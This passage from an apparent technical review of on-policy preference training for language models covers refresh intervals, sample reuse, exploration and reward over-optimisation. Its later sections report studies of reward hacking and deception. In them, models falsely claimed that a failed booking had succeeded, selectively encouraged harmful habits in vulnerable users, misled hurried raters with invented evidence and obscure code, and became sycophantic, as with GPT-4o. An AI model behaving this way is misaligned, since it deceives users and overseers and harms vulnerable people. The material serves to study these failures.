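Penalising the most likely token spreads probability over the alternatives, whereas penalising an unlikely one concentrates probability on the most likely token. Here the second token also loses a little probability, although it was not penalised. Li and colleagues attribute this squeezing effect to earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. On-policy training mostly penalises responses the policy often writes, but a fixed dataset can keep penalising responses it has almost stopped producing. This is another reason to prefer rejected responses that the policy might write.

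The penalty for a mistake also stops once the policy no longer makes it. But penalising mistakes can only redistribute probability among responses the policy was already reasonably likely to produce. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on mistakes alone worked where the model was already strong, but training on correct answers alone did better on logic tasks where it was weak. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training on only mistakes or only correct answers damaged reasoning as training continued. Training on mistakes alone only matched a standard method at 32 tries, and only for some models.

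*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the gradient from below-average samples was on average 28.0° from the total gradient, compared with 40.5° for above-average samples. The below-average samples therefore influenced the direction of the updates more, but this does not show that they did more to improve the policy.

Displacement can also occur in policy-gradient training. *ResRL* (2026) attributes drops in the likelihood of correct solutions under GRPO to interference between the gradients of correct and incorrect solutions. Its method penalizes incorrect solutions less where their internal representations overlap with those of correct ones.

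The choice of wrong solutions also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write coherent solutions that reach wrong answers, often through a subtle error of knowledge. Using these solutions improved results on three models, while simpler ways of choosing wrong solutions often left the policy worse than reinforcement learning alone. Such near misses are consistent with the advice to make pairs distinct, because unlike two refusals, a near miss and a correct solution differ in exactly what the policy needs to learn. The steps they share can still cause displacement, so an imitation term on the chosen answer is a sensible safeguard, since a program has already checked that answer.

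## How often to sample again, and when it stops helping

A team that trains a policy on its own responses must decide how often to refresh the copy of the model that generates them. Published experiments suggest that refreshing after every update is rarely necessary. Even frequent refreshing cannot help a policy learn from good responses that it never generates.

### The training loop

In Lanchantin and colleagues' setup, a generator produces the responses, a trainer updates the policy, and the generator receives the policy's current weights every $s$ updates. A team can keep the reference model fixed or refresh it at the same time.

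The same $s$ can amount to a small part of one dataset and several passes through another. The mathematics runs drew batches of 64 from about 257,000 problems, so 100 updates covered about 2.5% of them. The chat runs drew batches of 32 from 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates would go through them about three times.

### Results at different intervals

All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics tests.

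| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update, and offline DPO achieved just over half the gain on Math500. The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank the methods. The reported errors on Math500 for these rows are 1.1 to 1.3 points, and they cover variation from repeated sampling of answers, not from repeated training runs.

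On chat prompts, offline DPO fell much further behind. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to compare answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
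| DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The two middle columns are in the opposite order from the published table, whose headings seem to be wrong. Another table in the paper lists 32.0 and 62.8 as AlpacaEval scores from GPT-4o, and the error ranges also fit the corrected order. The correction barely affects the paper's conclusions. The average gain of online over offline DPO changes from 56.6% to 57.8% on AlpacaEval and from 45.6% to 44.4% on Arena-Hard.

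Refreshing every five or ten updates came close to fully online training on three of the four measures. On the fourth, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, $s = 10$ scored seven points lower than $s = 1$. Training on chat was also too unstable at $s = 100$ with the team's settings. An interval safe for a large set of mathematics problems may therefore be too long for a small set of chat prompts.

### What a judge's score measures

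The online DPO model won 83.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons with one judge and 62.8% with the other, but neither figure measures general ability. With GPT-4o as judge, this 8-billion-parameter model scored well above Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which got 43.5. Yet training on chat lowered the smaller model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while the larger model scored 67.2.

These scores are good evidence that the judges preferred the trained model's answers, and both judges rated online training above offline training. The scores are weak evidence about accuracy or knowledge. Answers also grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, though AlpacaEval corrects for length.

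Training on chat and mathematics prompts together avoided the drop in mathematics performance. The model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. When chat training came after mathematics training instead, the Math500 score fell to 33.3.

### The cost of refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight more for generation in most runs. With $s = 1$, the generator waits for each update and the trainer waits for each batch of responses. A longer interval lets them run at the same time.

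Suppose generating a batch takes 40 seconds and an update takes 20. Alternating between them takes 60 seconds per update. With $s = 10$, the generator can write ten batches while the trainer follows one batch behind, so ten updates take 420 seconds, or 42 each. With $s = 100$, the average is 40.2 seconds. In this example, nearly all the saving comes from raising $s$ from 1, which is fully online training, to 10. Longer intervals save more time when generation can be spread over many machines, because all the prompts in an interval can then run in parallel. The paper does not report how much time its runs saved.

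DPO takes less memory than GRPO because each update uses only two responses per prompt instead of a whole group. Larger groups didn't always help GRPO. Its Math500 score rose from 55.7 with four responses per prompt to 58.1 with eight, then fell to 57.6 with twelve.

### Settings that kept training stable

Online DPO sometimes diverged suddenly, and one remedy was to raise epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each average gradient by its typical size plus epsilon, so with a tiny epsilon even a weak gradient produces a full-sized step. For a gradient of $10^{-6}$, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ leaves 99% of the normal step, while an epsilon of $10^{-4}$ leaves 1%. The larger value suppresses steps that are mostly noise. It also slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset.

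| Setting | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Adam epsilon | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Limit on gradient size | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| KL weight $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Reference model | Refreshed with the generator | Fixed |

In mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made responses collapse to very short ones, and the reward fell. Short answers were more often correct at the start, which probably led the policy to keep shortening them. But the value of refreshing the reference model depends on the method. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), regular refreshes clearly improved the proposed method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model but made little difference to GRPO.

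### Using the same samples more than once

A team can also generate fewer samples by making several updates on each one. Tajwar and colleagues call the number of updates per sample $T$. In their Min Length task, PPO with $T = 8$ did about as well as with $T = 1$ after the same number of updates, using only an eighth as many samples. Best-of-N training improved when $T$ rose from 1 to 2, but heavier reuse hurt it. For RWR in the toy problem, more reuse generally slowed learning, although $T = 5$ beat $T = 2$.

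PPO tolerates reuse because of its clipping rule. For each token, it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the current policy's probability and the probability when the token was sampled, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is the clipping limit. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it. Once later updates have raised that to 12%, the expression stops growing, so the token no longer affects the update. Best-of-N has no such limit. Its loss keeps raising the likelihood of the selected response, which pulls the policy back towards the older version that wrote it and leaves less room to explore.

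Sample age can't fully explain why PPO learned more slowly from large batches in the earlier experiments. With $T = 8$, the last update uses samples at least seven updates old, which is older than any in the slowest of those runs. These results come from small models on a length task, so they justify trying two or more updates per sample but don't establish how many are safe.

Corrections for old samples have limits on larger models too. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) finds that, on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GRPO with such a correction works only with moderate refresh intervals. Lowering the sampling temperature allowed longer intervals, but only within a certain range of temperatures. A lower temperature also makes responses less varied, so it may make rare good responses even harder to find.

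### Is one round enough for a search agent?

Fresh samples are especially expensive for agents, which may search the web many times before answering. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 50 GRPO updates to a model with 8 billion parameters cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

They then trained their own agent without online reinforcement learning. They started with Qwen3-8B and ran SFT on 33,000 search records from proprietary models. The SFT model attempted each of a set of tasks several times, and a strong language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for a single round of DPO.

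| Benchmark | After SFT | After one round of DPO | WebExplorer-8B, trained online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

One round improved every score by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The resulting agent is competitive with an online-trained agent of the same size, but it got most of its ability from imitating stronger models. Online training can bring larger gains. WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, gained 6.7 to 15.8 points from reinforcement learning on the four benchmarks with scores from before and after, but DeepDive-9B gained at most three points and lost slightly on one test.

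The paper lists the search cost of offline training as zero, but the SFT model had to search while it produced the attempts. At the paper's rates of 15 searches per task and $1 per thousand searches, 21,000 attempts would cost about $315. A team pays this only once and can reuse the pairs. One round is a sensible first step when each attempt is expensive. The study did not test a second round, so another round might still help.

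### Responses too rare to reinforce

Rearranging the earlier formula for the chance of at least one good response shows how many samples a rare response requires. If its probability is $p$, the number needed to see it at least once with probability $q$ is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Probability per sample | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
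| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | About 693,000 | About 3 million |

A run that visits each prompt ten times and draws eight samples each time draws 80 samples per prompt. It has a 55% chance of finding a response whose probability $p$ is 1% per sample, but only a 0.8% chance if $p$ is 0.01%. This assumes that $p$ stays fixed. In practice, training on other prompts can raise $p$, so coverage can improve from round to round.

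Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models only for producing an exact film quotation.

| Model | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after SFT that included the quotation | 14.0% | 98.7% |

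The two Qwen3-1.7B rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the starting rate. But the same threshold doesn't apply everywhere. On one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%, slightly above the rate that was enough for the quotation, but reached only 10.2%.

The success rate rose to 92.2% when a language-model judge gave partial credit for five intermediate steps of the AIME solution. The judge had the solution to the experiment's only problem, so ordinary training would rarely have such a good signal. Even with partial credit, a version of the model trained to avoid the right answer still never gave it, although its average reward rose as it relearned some of the steps.

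*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a worst-case limit similar to the one Kim and colleagues describe. When only outcomes are rewarded, any training algorithm may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the starting model.

### Prompts with nothing to compare

A rare success isn't the only reason for a prompt to be wasted. With right-or-wrong rewards, DPO has to skip prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. GRPO learns nothing from them either, because every advantage is zero. With eight samples, the probability that a prompt is usable is

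$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance that eight independent samples include both a right and a wrong answer is 8% when the policy succeeds 1% of the time, 57% at 10%, 99% at 50% and 57% again at 90%. Lanchantin and colleagues estimate that their training skipped roughly half of the mathematics problems. As a policy improves, easy problems drop out because every answer is right, while the hardest ones may never contribute. Updating the generator more often will not make either group contribute, so a team has to change the prompts, the number of samples or the source of solutions.

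Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of the policy's ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to ten problems that the policy had solved only after many tries and ten that it had not solved at all. The team ran SFT on these solutions, then trained the policy with GRPO, and repeated the process three times.

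Across five starting models, adding a few well-chosen outside solutions raised the share of test problems solved within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Such solutions can therefore help more with the hardest problems than further rounds of training on the policy's own samples.

### Losing variety over rounds

On-policy training can also make useful responses rarer. If an unusual but correct approach makes up 5% of the policy's responses, 66% of groups of eight samples don't include it, while the common approach is reinforced almost every time. The next round then samples from a narrower policy.

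Lanchantin and colleagues measured this narrowing by entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. Entropy fell sharply in online and semi-online mathematics runs and less in chat runs. Adding a reward for higher entropy did not reliably prevent the fall. They did not detect a fall in offline DPO, but they measured entropy on responses from the original model, so they could have missed one.

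The effect is visible in the text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. Sixteen answers to the same AIME problem had on average 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 afterwards, when the model usually began with "Alright".

They then had the original model write an answer, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-try accuracy. With 256 tries, the combination solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so some of the lost variety was useful. The combination is a diagnostic tool because it has to run both models at every token.

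### Exploration bonuses

Some methods deliberately make the policy try unusual responses. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which Tengyang Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds one term to online DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha \log \pi(\tilde y \mid x), \qquad \tilde y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a response sampled from the reference model. Minimising the extra term lowers the probability of responses the reference model often produces and leaves more probability for others. If this raised the probability of a good response from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of sampling it at least once in 64 tries would rise from 6% to 47%.

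Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of comparisons needed that holds even if the reference model covers the best responses poorly. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, and the bound can still be very large when the possible policies write very different responses. In free text, most unusual responses are also bad, so the bonus may spread probability over nonsense. The bonus also has no lower bound, so $\alpha$ has to be small.

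A bonus can also reward novelty directly. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their search agent with a bonus of 0.1 for any attempt that retrieved a set of pages not yet seen in the batch. Because GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group, even a bonus this small can have a large effect. If all eight attempts in a group fail but two earn the bonus, those two get the same advantage as if they had been the only correct ones.

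### New abilities or greater reliability?

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between making new behaviour reachable and improving behaviour already within reach. Current evidence from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly shows improvement in behaviour the model could already reach.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 published reasoning models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. It divides each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means answering before the token limit, and reliability means being right after finishing. Reach is the reasoning model's success on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems that the reasoning model failed in the same way.

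To illustrate the first two parts, suppose training raises the share of finished answers from 60% to 90% and accuracy on finished answers from 70% to 72%. Overall accuracy rises from 42% to 64.8%. Finishing more answers accounts for 21.6 points of the gain (0.30 × 0.72), and higher reliability accounts for 1.2 points (0.60 × 0.02).

On physics problems, finishing added 7.8 points on average for the four models whose starting versions often ran out of tokens. For the other 16, reliability added 3.2 points and finishing only 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% remained convincing after more sampling and a check of the solutions. All 20 models started from versions that already reasoned at length, so these results may not extend to ordinary base models.

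Experiments with search agents provide some evidence that training can add new abilities. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on 100 questions for which the second search depends on the result of the first. The trained agent solved 81 within 64 tries, compared with 77 before training. It solved five new questions and failed one it had solved before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SFT on expert records for the same training questions reduced the number solved to 73. On mathematics without search, the GRPO-trained model gained three problems and lost three.

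These studies used rewards for correct answers, so they do not directly measure what on-policy preference training adds to chat. A team can run a similar test by sampling 64 responses per prompt before and after training and counting the prompts with at least one good response. It should then draw more samples for every prompt where only one version of the model gave a good response, because many apparent gains and losses disappear with more sampling.

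## When training exploits the judge's mistakes

Repeated sampling helps a policy find both good responses that it rarely writes and rare bad responses that the judge overrates. In a fixed dataset, the judge's mistakes affect only the responses it contains. On-policy training keeps producing new responses and reinforces those the judge scores highest, so it also works as a search for the judge's mistakes.

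### How selection multiplies a rare error

Suppose that 2% of a policy's responses are poor but get the judge's top score, which no other response gets. The judge makes no other mistakes. If a team labels random pairs, about 4% will contain exactly one of these responses, so the judge will be right on about 96% of pairs, which is accurate enough that most developers would trust it.

Now suppose the team samples 16 responses to each prompt and uses the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. The chance that at least one of the 16 fools the judge is $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28%, so 28% of the chosen responses are poor. If training on these pairs raises the share of responses that fool the judge from 2% to 10%, then 81% of the chosen responses in the next round are poor.

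| Samples per prompt | Poor response chosen, if 2% fool the judge | Poor response chosen, if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 4 | 8% | 34% |
| 16 | 28% | 81% |
| 64 | 73% | Over 99% |

A KL penalty slows this process but does not prevent it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The policy produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score that is highest for the third response, which gives rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The table shows the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for these numbers.

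| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of the third response | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The reward rises in every row. True acceptability rises at first, because the reward correctly separates the two common responses, and then falls as the policy moves to the third response. A team that checked the reward only against the policy's early output would conclude that the reward was sound.

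*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised against them with PPO or by sampling $n$ responses and keeping the best. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

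$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The team chose the formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

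Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but didn't change the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

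DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed summarisation dataset, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. The win rate rose and then fell with all three losses as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

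A fixed dataset therefore protects a policy only from the judge's mistakes on responses outside the dataset. The policy can still generalise wrongly from the pairs in it. Tang and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall in both offline and online training, but online runs generally performed better at equal KL.

Neither of the two scaling studies worked out exactly how far a given number of comparisons allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit:

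$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in average gold reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and a KL divergence above 5.3 cannot raise that limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit on the gain is 3.9 standard deviations and the KL threshold is 7.6, so ten times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only about 20%.

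The proof assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution and that the team chose its comparisons without knowing the rewards. Nobody knows $p$ for a real model, so the formula shows the trend but can't be used to set a budget. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Either way, growth was far slower than $\sqrt{M}$. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from one fixed model, so the result still needs testing on policies that are being trained.

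### Retraining the judge on new samples

A team can have raters label the policy's latest responses, then retrain the reward model on the newly labeled data. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict that, if the constants stay the same, covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds instead of one would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold reward. The second round would add as much as the third and fourth together.

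Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. After one round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

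Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was also safer than continuing from the last policy. The continued policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not get above zero in the third or fourth.

The new labels also have to cover the right responses. In the example above, a team that labels eight ordinary samples has only a 15% chance of seeing even one that fools the judge. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a way to find such responses before the real training begins:

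1. Train a trial policy against the uncorrected judge, so that it moves towards whatever the judge overrates.
2. Sample from the trial policy, and keep improbable responses more often than probable ones. This brings in a wider range of mistakes.
3. Have experts label the responses kept, and correct the judge.
4. Train the original policy again, this time against the corrected judge.

They tested this on clinical notes. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. The starting policy invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of notes. They corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the policy with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the starting policy, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the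 procedure above. A stronger language model stood in for physicians, so the study shows that the choice of samples matters but not that doctors would approve the notes.

In a second test, the judge rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. The starting model was wrong on 3.1% of questions, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on samples chosen by the new method reduced it to 2.1%. This was an easy setting because each question had only two possible answers and each label exactly corrected the judge's score for that answer.

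### Mistakes about one answer and mistakes about a category

Some of a judge's mistakes affect only the model's answers to the prompts where they occurred, while others teach the model a rule that it applies to other prompts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) separated the two kinds in 814 training runs. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and either answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

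When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised that answer for that question. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the model trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but the difference was three points on new questions.

When the judge wrongly rejected nearly a whole category of answers, the effect spread much further. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known, though none of them had appeared in training. To confirm the cause, the team switched to a more lenient grader and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. The model refused to name 5% of the capitals when all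 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

The model could still name the capitals. When the team blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because the model refused less often on other kinds of question.

A dozen systematic label errors can therefore do more harm than hundreds of random ones if the systematic errors all involve something the model can recognise in a new prompt.

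### When the judge is a person in a hurry

Retraining on new labels works only if the raters notice the policy's mistakes. The gold models in the experiments above could not be fooled, by definition. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct decisions.

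For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar answers and another on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the raters checked code. The last column of the table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
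|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the output, but its correctness barely improved. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test its raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test a rater tried.

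The raters were not careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before. When the team instead trained on true correctness, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. The models are small and old, and the programming reward was deliberately narrow. But the general reward for questions had much the same effect, and it came from a widely used source of votes.

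### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users who press a thumbs-up button usually spend even less time than these raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on simulated user ratings of its latest conversations. It used KTO, a loss that needs only good and bad ratings instead of pairs. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The simulated users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

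In another setting, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged the habit in their conversations, while behaving properly with everyone else. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either. Adding safety data during training reduced the harm only slightly. Removing conversations that a language-model judge flagged worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

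Language models simulated the users, and the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users may give weaker clues. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to treat a small group differently, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in deployed products.

OpenAI has described a milder case in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

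OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable responses. The post reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

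The company's checks also failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It chose to launch based on the positive evaluation and trial results.

### Models that judge their own outputs

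A policy can also judge its own responses, which saves the cost of outside labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and score them itself. They then trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Over two self-judged rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and it became slightly better at predicting human rankings. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and that version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length, so part of the gain may reflect the benchmark's bias toward longer answers.

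The danger is that the judge shares the policy's mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on signals from one AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degeneracy. If the judge also changes during training, it can start to favor the policy's new habits, with nothing outside the loop to correct it.

Yue and Vance avoided this drift by keeping the judge fixed. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the policy for giving the most common answer, or for replying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. The method needed no labels, and on average it came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key on a 100-point scale. The policy refused to answer for only about a tenth of the former-state capitals it had known.

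The method works because it mostly teaches a model to use its existing confidence, so it can't correct an error that the model makes confidently. When at least 20 of the 32 samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about one time in seven, and the vote would tend to reinforce those errors. The experiment used a single round and short answers with a clear majority, so it provides little evidence about essays or long-running loops.

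An optimisation loop can exploit a judge without training any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a language-model judge's score. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent wrap every explanation in standard phrases full of them. The score rose, but the explanations were no better. Tuning the judge led to a similar problem, as it then agreed with people on 80% of the small set used for tuning but only 51.9% of the full set.

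### When no available judge can rank the answers

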